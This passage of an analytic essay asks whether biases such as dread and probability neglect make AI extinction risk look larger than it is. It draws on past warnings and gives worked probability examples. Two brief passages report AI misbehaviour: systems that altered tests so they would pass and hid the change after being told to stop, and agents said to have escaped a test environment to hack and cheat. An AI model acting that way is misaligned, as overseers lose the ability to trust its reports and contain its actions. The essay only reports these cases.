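Their argument is a good reason not to treat an expert's 10 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true figure is close to zero. In places they also write as though they had a figure of their own in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies that an optimist would say about 1 in 7,000.

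### P(doom) in 2026

These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his estimate that the chance of extinction from AI is more than 10 per cent. People in the AI industry call such a figure their *P(doom)*, short for probability of doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and listed some well-known examples. They ranged from "more than 0" (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) to more than 95 per cent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent.

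Part of this spread may come from people answering different questions. A P(doom) often has no deadline, and even a stated deadline is easily lost. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" and a few lines later writes of AI destroying humanity by 2030. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, but over four years it is about 2.6 per cent a year. It is also unclear what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noted that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no similar baseline, because companies work on making it controllable in order to sell it.

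Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, took the disagreement as the main lesson. The Irish Times quotes her view that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She is right that most of the numbers must be badly wrong, but if they range from near zero to 95 per cent, many could be too low. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closest, which is hard to reconcile with everyone being clueless.

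Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called a P(doom) of 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford doubts that swapping such figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He is more interested in a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind superforecasting, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of several sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

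Whether AI systems forecast as well as the best people is in dispute. *The copier line* describes a July 2026 report in which the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had matched superforecasters on a standard test. Good Judgment, a superforecasting organisation, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The test uses questions that resolve soon, so even if AI models clearly outscored people, that would be little evidence of how well they forecast a billion deaths.

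The range of disaster sizes is a better idea than the choice of forecaster. Small disasters happen often enough to check forecasts against them, and if they follow a regular pattern, forecasters could extend it to larger ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. That works for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same physics, but accidents that cost a billion pounds might have different causes from a loss of control over AI. If so, a good record of forecasting such accidents would be no guide to how well someone can forecast a loss of control.

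## Past warnings that were called exaggerated

Nobody can yet judge whether a forecast of human extinction is right, but there are many past warnings about other dangers that critics called exaggerated. A critic who blames bias is claiming both that the fear has a certain psychological cause and that the danger is smaller than people think. Experiments can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence about the hazard.

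### Love Canal and Alar

In the 1940s and early 1950s a chemical company buried about 20,000 tonnes of waste in Love Canal, a disused canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and builders later put a school and houses beside it. By 1978 chemicals had seeped into basements. Residents feared cancer, miscarriages and birth defects, and the authorities eventually moved hundreds of families away. In 1989 an American television programme broadcast an environmental group's estimate that Alar, a chemical that kept apples from dropping too early, would give some children cancer. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops within months.

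Waste dumps and Alar were among Sunstein's original examples of probability neglect. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) again used Love Canal and Alar as examples, and based the diagnosis largely on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) had already applied the findings of those experiments to abandoned waste dumps. According to Reason's *Fear Itself*, the 2011 paper reached no conclusion about what the government should have done in these cases, so it had no standard for calling the response an overreaction.

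Later evidence was mixed in both cases. New York's health department followed former residents of Love Canal for decades and found no overall excess of cancer, but more babies than expected had been born prematurely there before the evacuation. The Environmental Protection Agency settled on a lower estimate of Alar's potency than the environmental group had used, but still classed it as a probable human carcinogen. The fear of Alar was probably too great but had some basis.

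The best argument that Americans overreacted to buried waste is the cost of cleaning it up. Love Canal led to Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up such sites. Reason cites a study by Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton, who found that at most sites Superfund spent an average of more than $100 million for every case of cancer it avoided, while the Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $9.1 million. The study's figure counts only cancer, and a wasteful national programme does not mean that the families at Love Canal were wrong to leave. But the study is evidence about waste sites, unlike an experiment on electric shocks.

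### Overpopulation and the year-2000 fault

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but nothing close to that happened. The world's population has more than doubled since, and famine has killed a much smaller share of it than in the first half of the twentieth century. New varieties of wheat and rice are much of the reason. Even so, Ehrlich's prediction can't be defended as a warning that people heeded in time, because he had written that the deaths would come despite any emergency programme.

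Ehrlich's best-known critic, the economist Julian Simon, argued mainly from prices and harvests, and his case did not depend on why Ehrlich's readers were afraid. He thought scarcity would raise prices and lead people to find substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. Simon won, although he would have lost the same bet in some other decades.

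The year-2000 fault is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900, and people feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many commentators concluded that the danger had been imaginary. They pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent much less, also had little trouble.

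This comparison is a good reason to think that some of the spending was unnecessary. But countries that started late could use corrected software that suppliers had already written for other customers, and some of them relied less on computers. The quiet New Year's Day also doesn't disprove that engineers found and repaired real date errors before the deadline, which they did.

### COVID-19: the diagnosis

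Writers began blaming bias for fear of the new coronavirus almost as soon as the fear appeared. On 1 February 2020, an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed part of the fear to the availability heuristic, because earlier scares over Ebola and Zika came readily to mind. About ten days later, when the United States had 12 confirmed cases, the psychologist David DeSteno argued in The New York Times that emotion was biasing people's decisions. *Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (Ritchie, 2020) reports that DeSteno thought the facts did not warrant quarantines or monitoring.

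Two days later, Ritchie reports, the same newspaper quoted Paul Slovic, who said that feelings "don't do arithmetic very well" and that people were concentrating on the deaths instead of the 98 per cent or so who recovered. But if 110 million Americans, a third of the population, caught a disease that kills 2 per cent of those infected, 2.2 million would die. The real rate was lower because many mild cases went uncounted, but even half a per cent would mean 550,000 deaths.

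Sunstein gave the fullest argument that bias was inflating fear of COVID-19 in a Bloomberg Opinion column on 28 February 2020, when there were just over 83,000 confirmed cases worldwide. He granted that no one could specify the magnitude of the threat, but thought it clear that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He attributed this to probability neglect and cited the electric shock study as evidence. The disease was new and could be fatal, which he considered "more than enough" to trigger the bias. He predicted that unless the disease was soon contained, it would cause much more fear and economic disruption than the actual risk justified. He wrote that officials should tell people directly how low their risk was.

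Sunstein had some grounds for this. He was writing about the risk to individuals at that moment, he called the situation "very fluid", and most people in North America and Europe were indeed unlikely to catch the virus that week. But the probability that mattered was the one for the coming months, and in an epidemic the two can be far apart. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are infected, and that the number doubles every three days if nobody does anything. A month later it has doubled ten times:

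100 × 2^10 = 102,400

The chance that a given resident is infected has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. Someone who stays at home on the first day because they expect the chance to reach 1 in 10 has not neglected probability.

He predicted that fear would exceed the risk if the disease was not contained, but the risk would be large in that case. To show that the fear was excessive, he needed to compare the actual risk with how likely people thought they were to fall ill, and he gave evidence of neither.

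Gerd Gigerenzer's article "Why What Does Not Kill Us Makes Us Panic" appeared on 12 March, the day after Italy announced its 827th death. In Ritchie's account, Gigerenzer acknowledged that nobody knew how bad the epidemic would be, then argued that people were likely to overreact. He compared it to terrorist attacks, which kill relatively few people but attract great attention, and to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which caused much fear but few deaths in Europe. He thought people with better "risk literacy" could approach such situations more calmly.

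The comparison with terrorism fails because people with the virus can infect others, while victims of a bombing cannot. The death toll of an attack is a fair measure of its size, but the toll so far in a growing epidemic mostly reflects how early it is. Quartz's *The psychology of coronavirus fear and how to overcome it* made a similar comparison between about 3,500 deaths from the virus and the 20,000 to 52,000 American deaths from flu since October. Swine flu was a more reasonable precedent, but so was the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions.

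### COVID-19: the outcome

By the end of March Italy had more than 10,000 deaths and Spain nearly 6,000, and New York was setting up makeshift morgues. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Sunstein changed his position within four weeks. On 26 March he wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*, that extensive precautions were "amply justified", without mentioning his February column. This time he relied on estimates of the hazard. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam had calculated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $17 trillion, or over $8 trillion after adjusting for the victims' ages. Linda Thunström and colleagues had found that a stricter policy would have a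 net benefit of about $5 trillion.

Ritchie objected that the psychologists could learn very little about a pandemic from a study in which 156 students imagined electric shocks. He also pointed out that it is just as easy to name biases that produce too little fear, such as underestimating exponential growth and looking for evidence that supports what one hopes is true. A psychologist could easily have used these to explain why the public was too calm in February 2020. Ritchie wrote with a month's hindsight, but a critic in Merion West who claimed no special knowledge of medicine had attacked Sunstein's column within about a week of its publication.

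Project Syndicate's *Who's afraid of COVID-19?* kept part of the diagnosis, describing fear as "often overwhelming reason", but conceded that delay had led to large-scale illness and death in Italy, Spain and the United States. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) rejected it, arguing that Sunstein had not been justified in applying the concept to the pandemic. In 2021 Sunstein published *Noise*, a book about errors of judgement written with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. Air Mail's review, *Breaking the Sound Barrier*, opened by quoting his February 2020 column as an example of being wrong.

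The pandemic does not refute the experimental evidence for probability neglect, since neglect can leave people with too little fear as well as too much. Sunstein was wrong to infer the size and direction of people's error from the presence of the bias.

One can also think the fear was justified but some of the precautions were too expensive. In June 2020, a post on the legal blog Balkinization estimated the cost of an earlier American shutdown, starting on 8 March, at roughly $40 billion and its health benefits at $34 billion, which the writers called "a close call". *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression* reported that compulsory measures in the United States probably had positive net benefits compared with what people were already doing to protect themselves, but that these benefits might be close to zero. The more frightened people stayed at home voluntarily, the less a government order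 could add, so a small benefit from the order is not evidence that they were too frightened.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Five famous cases can't show how often critics are right when they call a fear exaggerated. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a larger test, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged examples of needless regulation of health and environmental risks, then checked each of the 88 they found against scientific reviews.

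They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent), that the activity did not pose that risk. Four of the 88 cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Love Canal |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
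| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Alar |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were a maize disease in 1971, food irradiation and swine flu in 1976. Most of the false positives do not look like products of public dread. Officials put a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists only later learned that the mechanism probably doesn't apply to humans. Food irradiation fits the dread account best, since consumers resisted it long after international reviews had found it safe.

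Swine flu shows how a reasonable decision can lead to a false alarm. Twelve soldiers at an army base fell ill with a virus resembling the one from 1918, and one died. Previous new strains had always led to major epidemics, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme stopped after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Yet the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people there. Counting only the economic losses, Ford's programme was worth its planned price if it had more than a 3.5 per cent chance of preventing a similar pandemic. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. This would have reduced the harm from a false alarm but risked acting too late in a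 real epidemic.

Hansen and Tickner drew on an earlier study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox objected that the study had classed many uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said it had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as causes. He argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real.

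The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of precautionary regulation, objected on Cambridge Network that Hansen and Tickner's review counted an alarm as false only if a regulator had acted on it. The group misreported how the review had classified the MMR vaccine, but its objection matters here. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, so the parental fear that lowered vaccination rates in Britain was plainly exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner left it out because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine, which makes sense in a study of regulation but not in a count of mistaken fears.

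The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the definition. Counting every unresolved case and every unregulated alarm as false would raise it from four to 47, which is certainly too many because some of those hazards were real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but still conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. Their data cannot support that comparison, because they collected accusations of overreaction, not warnings in general. The review does show that many of the accusations were premature, since Hansen and Tickner judged that in 32 of the 88 cases the science had not settled whether there was a danger.

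### Why past warnings are hard to count

When a warning helps prevent a disaster, there is no disaster to show that the warning was needed. Nautilus' *The Pandemic Is Showing Us How to Live with Uncertainty* (2020) observed on 17 March that if people could one day laugh at their panic, they should consider it a blessing.

The size of this problem depends on how good the prevention is. Suppose it is equally likely that a computer fault is serious or harmless. A serious fault will cause a disaster 90 per cent of the time if nobody acts, and repairs remove 95 per cent of that risk. Then, if nothing goes wrong:

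chance that the fault was serious, without repairs = 0.10 / (0.10 + 1) ≈ 9%

chance that the fault was serious, after repairs = 0.955 / (0.955 + 1) ≈ 49%

A quiet New Year's Day in 2000 would have been strong evidence that the Y2K fault was harmless if no one had repaired it, but after good repairs it is almost no evidence. People whose warnings were nonsense can also say that precautions prevented the disaster, so that claim needs independent support, such as a record of the errors that engineers fixed or a comparison with places that did nothing.

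The choice of cases creates another problem. People remember a failed warning as a scare, but they remember one that came true as part of the history of asbestos or the ozone layer. The selection also reflects the purposes of whoever collects the cases. Most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a few books critical of regulation, and the agency's previous volume, from 2001, consisted entirely of dangers that authorities had ignored. It would be better to start with warnings as they were issued, before anyone knew the outcome. Mazur came closer to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, which examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and looked for features visible from the outset that distinguished the true ones.

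Even a perfect list of past warnings would not help much in judging warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Suppose humanity faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction on 20 occasions, and someone gave an accurate warning each time. The chance of surviving all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If humanity survived, historians would find 20 warnings and no extinctions, just as they would if all the warnings had been foolish. The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world is therefore little evidence of how careful the people who made them were, although a person who repeatedly names a date and is wrong still deserves less trust.

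### Diagnosing bias before measuring the hazard

The critics in these cases who had the best arguments had studied the hazard. Simon looked at prices, toxicologists worked out how saccharin affects rats, and Viscusi and Hamilton calculated what each avoided cancer cost. Sunstein's second column on the pandemic is far more convincing than his first because it does the same. These cases are too few, and too conveniently chosen, to give a success rate, but diagnosing bias without studying the hazard has a clear weakness. Sunstein diagnosed bias because the disease was new and could be fatal, which is true of every serious new epidemic, so he would have reached the same diagnosis whether the virus went on to kill a thousand people or fifteen million.

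An estimate of the death toll was possible when Sunstein wrote. By 28 February, epidemiologists had published figures for how fast the virus spread and what share of known patients it killed. The figures were uncertain, but multiplying them would have given a range of possible death tolls, and researchers could have surveyed people about how many deaths they expected. If the public's answers had been above that range, he would have had evidence of excessive fear, and probability neglect would have been one possible explanation.

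## Arguments that bias makes AI risk look too large

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes Coxon's charge that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported Coxon in a reply that gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, share human aims.

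Some critics answered with arguments about AI itself. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, nobody had properly explained how they would kill everyone. If he is right, the probability is lower than Hubinger thinks, whatever Hubinger's state of mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the three arguments they think are most popular in the media, none of which depends on the psychology of the people who worry. The first is that the subject distracts from present harms, the second is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings that people should correct anyway, and the third is that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster.

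Other critics tried to explain the fear instead.

### A hazard with every fright factor

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz of The New York Times that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He said AI causes great concern because it "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control". Soumaya Keynes made the point more fully in a Financial Times column that El Cronista published in Spanish. She took a list of "fright factors" from a review by the statistician David Spiegelhalter and said AI meets all of them. The factors, familiar from the rating surveys, are lack of control, catastrophic potential, possible death, poor understanding, novelty and delayed harm.

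She also warns about the availability heuristic, because people constantly talk about P(doom), and about the affect heuristic. For example, someone irritated by the hum of a new data centre next door may find it easier to believe that AI will trick a president into starting a nuclear war.

The strongest version of the argument is that AI would alarm people even if it were harmless. A technology with all six qualities would frighten them whether its chance of killing everyone was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, so their alarm is no evidence of which figure is right.

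The rating surveys support only part of this argument. Dreaded hazards got higher risk ratings on average, but in the 2013 survey, hazards that seemed new and poorly understood got lower ones. There is therefore less evidence for Hammitt's comment about new risks than for his comment about control.

### When the cause of a belief is also evidence for it

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a *debunking argument*. It gives people a reason to trust a belief less because of how they came to hold it. Freud, for example, argued that belief in God comes from wishful thinking. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, gives the usual form, which for AI would run:

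1. Dread produced the belief that AI may well kill everyone.
2. Dread is a defective way of forming such beliefs.
3. So the belief is irrational.

Even a sound argument of this form would not show that the belief is false. It would only remove one reason for holding it.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Richard Joyce, a philosopher who uses debunking arguments against morality, proposed that a belief loses its justification once someone can completely explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. Egeland reports Shaun Nichols's objection that some beliefs of this kind are still reasonable. Someone can fully explain a woman's belief that she will be at work at eight tomorrow from her plans and habits, without assuming that she will get there. Her belief is reasonable even if a rail strike then keeps her from arriving.

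Nichols's objection matters for AI because extinction, if it comes, lies in the future, so it cannot cause anyone's beliefs today. Joyce's test would debunk Hubinger's estimate, but it would also debunk every weather forecast and Marcus's confidence that people will survive.

Another proposal is that a belief is suspect if the person would have held it even if it were false. That seems closer to what is wrong with dread, but Egeland quotes a counterexample from Roger White, in which a jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match. The jurors can reasonably believe that nobody planted all this evidence, yet they would believe the same thing if someone had, because they would have seen the same evidence.

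White (2010), *You just believe that because*, also pointed out that a cause of a belief can be a reason for it. In one example, a man believes that Tom's baby is a boy because of something he remembers, and the memory both explains and justifies his belief.

Several of the fright factors are also evidence of danger. A machine that nobody can switch off is more dangerous than the same machine with a working switch, so learning that AI is hard to control should raise a person's estimate of the risk as well as their fear. A technology cannot cause extinction without catastrophic potential. Novelty is weaker evidence, but engineers have had less time to find the faults in a new technology, and delayed harm gives people less warning. By contrast, whether people chose to run a risk can affect how frightening it is without changing the odds of harm.

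Dread is still an unreliable guide to probability. Nerve gas could kill enormous numbers of people but rarely does, so it is a mistake to conclude that AI will probably kill everyone just because it could. Dread is evidence of danger only to the extent that people dread dangerous things more often than safe ones.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies are very dangerous and 90 are not. People dread 8 of the dangerous ones and 36 of the safe ones:

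likelihood ratio = (8/10) / (36/90) = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2

chance that a dreaded technology is dangerous = 8 / (8 + 36) ≈ 18%

Most of the dreaded technologies are safe, so a critic could fairly call the public easily frightened. Yet a dreaded technology has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous, nearly double the 10 per cent for technologies overall. Dread would be worthless as evidence only if people dreaded the same share of safe technologies as dangerous ones, 80 per cent, or 72 of the safe ones. Even then, a dreaded technology would have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous.

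The example also shows how dread can inflate a belief. Suppose people dread exactly the 44 technologies that are hard to control. Someone who knows that AI is hard to control should already put the probability at 18 per cent. If he then notices that he is frightened and treats this as a further warning, he counts the same fact twice, doubling the odds again to reach about 31 per cent. The fright-factor argument is therefore a good objection to people who add their fear to what they know about AI, but a poor one to people who have examined the control problem itself and think it unsolved. If the critic has not examined that problem, the argument has the same gap as Sunstein's February 2020 column on COVID-19.

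### Fear that came before the evidence

Broad and Metz also write that many AI executives and researchers held these dire beliefs before the technology had proved powerful, and take the danger seriously partly because they always have. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when such fears were spreading through the effective altruism movement there. He thinks too many people now "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the debate is still framed as it was before neural networks took off.

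This is potentially more damaging than the charge about dread, because a person who fits every event to a story cannot learn from any of them. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and thinks a safety test is equally likely to go well or badly. If a bad result would raise her estimate to 30 per cent, then a good one has to lower it to 10:

½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20%

Now suppose she would stay at 20 per cent after a good result, because she thinks a clever AI would hide its intentions. Her average estimate after the test would then be 25 per cent. She expects the test to make her more worried, which means she is counting evidence in one direction only.

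Critics could look for this pattern by asking worried researchers, before a test, how each result would affect their estimates. Korman and DeMoss instead give their impressions of people they have met. Some sceptics would also struggle to answer that question. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about AI that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong, and many people in both camps have held their views for years.

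An early belief can also count in a person's favour if it led to predictions that came true. People worried about AI argued long ago that it would be difficult to specify what people want from an AI, and that a system might satisfy its instructions in perverse ways. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares describes users' reports of AI systems that altered a test to make it easier to pass. When told to stop, some systems apologised, did it again and hid the change. Soares takes this as a sign that the AI in some sense knows what its users want and does something else. These are second-hand reports from an advocate, and cheating on a test is far less serious than killing everyone, but the reported behaviour is the sort that these people predicted.

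Some critics suspect that financial interests exaggerate AI risk more than biases of memory do. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the thesis of existential risk "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions other people can't understand, and now seems to believe it. Marcus accepts that the staff of AI companies are sincere, but thinks their warnings attract investors.

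Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products. An employee whose salary depends on AI has at least as much incentive to think it safe as to think it dangerous.

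The bluntest version of this argument is in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows*, which says the case for worrying about such threats is "always emotional, never rational". That is hard to maintain about everyone who worries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns against "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk but adds that many people have thought about it soberly for years. If he is right on both counts, the charge applies to only some of those who worry, and a critic has to show which ones.

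### Risks that research cannot shrink

Ben Garfinkel (2022) makes the most careful argument of this kind, without claiming that anyone has made a mistake. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord ranked engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies above nuclear war and climate change. He also called the case for danger from AI the book's most speculative case for a major risk.

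Garfinkel argues that when people first hear about one of the few most plausible threats, they can reasonably think there may be roughly a 10 per cent chance that it is a major one. If they could then study it until everything was clear, there would be a 90 per cent chance that they ended up less worried. Climate scientists can come close to this because they have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts. Nobody had anything comparable for AI, so people kept their first impression.

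In a reply to a reader, he simplified this to two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays. A player gives each machine a 10 per cent chance of paying. Research will reveal the first machine's type, but the second has no markings and its type will stay unknown. Most likely, the player will soon learn that the first machine never pays, and will still give the second a 10 per cent chance of paying.

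The effect on a ranking is easy to calculate. Take five threats that each start at 10 per cent, and suppose that scientists can settle four of them, independently of one another, while the fifth is AI. The chance that all four turn out to be harmless is:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

AI will therefore top the list about two times in three purely because nobody could study it, so its position is not evidence that AI is especially dangerous.

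Garfinkel does not think the worry is irrational, however. The player with two machines should keep pulling the mysterious one's lever, because a 10 per cent chance of a prize is better than none. In the same way, people should put more effort into a threat that still has a 10 per cent chance of being real than into one that scientists have ruled out. Better-informed observers will probably later think these people worried too much. But a clearer understanding could also show that AI is far more dangerous than they thought, and the 10 per cent is the average of both possibilities.

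A reader accepted the reasoning and disputed the starting figure. So many things can provoke the thought "maybe that could be a huge threat", he wrote, that he would expect to dismiss about 99 per cent of them later. If he put the dismissed ones at 1 per cent and the remaining one in a hundred at certain doom, his present estimate should be at most:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

Another reader replied that the right group might contain ten threats rather than a hundred. With the first reader's other numbers, that gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11 per cent. Garfinkel also intended the 10 per cent figure only for the most plausible threats. For a collapse in the number of honeybees, he would start below 1 per cent.

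So the answer depends mostly on which other cases AI is compared with. A passage on Richard Hanania's website gives two comparisons. Of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none has killed humanity. But about a dozen times, an ancestor of modern humans gave rise to a more intelligent species, and none of those ancestors survives. The inventions suggest a risk below 10 per cent and the ancestors a risk above it, so someone starting from either would need strong evidence to arrive at 10 per cent. Garfinkel starts low and thinks that some worriers start near 50 per cent.

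Parts of his description of the evidence are out of date. In 2022 he listed abstract arguments with vague terms such as "intelligence", rough analogies, the single example of human evolution, guesses about how future developers would behave, and experiments on systems such as programs that learned to play video games. Researchers can now study AI agents that write software and act on the internet, which are much closer to the systems people fear. Keynes mentions a swarm of such agents that had recently escaped from a test environment to hack and cheat. The developers now exist, and some have said publicly what they believe. There are still problems with the vague terms, the single example from evolution, and the chance that future systems will differ from present ones.

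The new evidence need not change an estimate much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cheating agents are 1.5 times as likely to appear if AI is a major threat as they are if engineers can fix the problem. Someone who gave the major threat a 10 per cent chance should then raise that to about 14 per cent. Good behaviour in tests should lower the estimate, but perhaps not by much, since Garfinkel doubted that anyone could become really confident that AI was safe even if it was.

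### Reasons the risk may look too small

Keynes does not conclude that people exaggerate the danger. The escaped agents did not break into most people's email, so most people have no bad experience to remember. Nobody has experienced human extinction, which makes it easy to underestimate. People tend to prefer things as they are, which can lead them to do too little. Dislike can also lower an estimate, since someone who finds *longtermists* (people who give great weight to future generations) smug and tiresome may dismiss what they say about AI.

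She also describes recent research that attributes many biases to mental effort. Working out what is happening is tiring, and people who are very unsure adjust their beliefs less when new information arrives. For AI, that would keep both worried and calm people close to their current views.

Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, thinks the public underreacts. He imagines a new, cheap and abundant kind of nuclear power that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. Most people, he supposes, would want to hold off. Hubinger put the risk from AI higher, and over a much shorter period, yet development continued. Wiggins attributes the difference to feeling, since the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind while AI seems like a helpful tool. He expects that a long power cut caused by AI would change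 people's minds more than any stated probability.

The two cases in his comparison differ in more than the feeling they evoke, though. The 10 per cent is stipulated in the nuclear example but is one man's estimate for AI, so people who think he is wrong can consistently oppose the reactor and use a chatbot. A fairer test would be to ask people about a nuclear technology and a form of AI with the same stipulated odds and benefits.

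Familiarity may have the effect that Wiggins describes. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) suggested that people had stopped talking about AI catastrophe and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later the subject was widely covered in the news again. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts the lack of action on AI with forty years of treaties, scientific panels and spending on climate change. This shows that governments treat the two risks differently, but Garfinkel's argument offers an explanation that doesn't involve bias, since it is much clearer what to do about a risk that scientists can measure.

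The people who build AI also have biases. Andrew Critch's 2018 draft, *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, lists several that he thought had survived psychology's replication crisis. People tend to overestimate their control over events, an effect that one review examined in 53 experiments. They think they are less likely than their peers to suffer accidents and illnesses. They come to like what they see often, as an analysis of 208 experiments confirmed. Teams also keep investing in failing approaches. A developer with these biases would trust a familiar system too much and change course too late.

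But Critch chose his list as selectively as others chose the fright factors. He says he left out exaggerated fear because it did not seem to be holding AI back. He also says that one entry, insensitivity to the size of a harm, can make estimates too high or too low.

Some distortions affect people's sense of how bad extinction would be, rather than how likely it is. Keynes observes that many people see little difference between a catastrophe that kills billions and one that kills everybody, although more of them think extinction especially bad once they hear that the lost future might have been wonderful. Their first answers may therefore understate how bad it would be. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes the opposite error. As in Pascal's wager, someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad will prioritise it however small its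 probability. This is a good objection to reasoning with infinities, but Hubinger doesn't need them, since a 10 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million.

Fear can also be harmful without being exaggerated. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over these forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people freeze or hand power to anyone who promises safety. That is a reason to be careful about how an estimate of 10 per cent is publicised, but it doesn't affect whether the estimate is right.

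### Which biases apply to AI

The table lists what each bias requires and which part of a person's judgement it would distort. It omits Garfinkel's mechanism because that mechanism involves no error.

| Bias | What it requires | Does AI qualify? | Acts on | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | A strong feeling about the thing | Yes, though extinction frightens people and chatbots please them | Belief | Either |
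| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind | Partly: constant news, but no past extinction | Belief | Either |
| Pull towards the middle of the scale | Little idea of the true figure | Yes | Belief | Up, if the risk is small |
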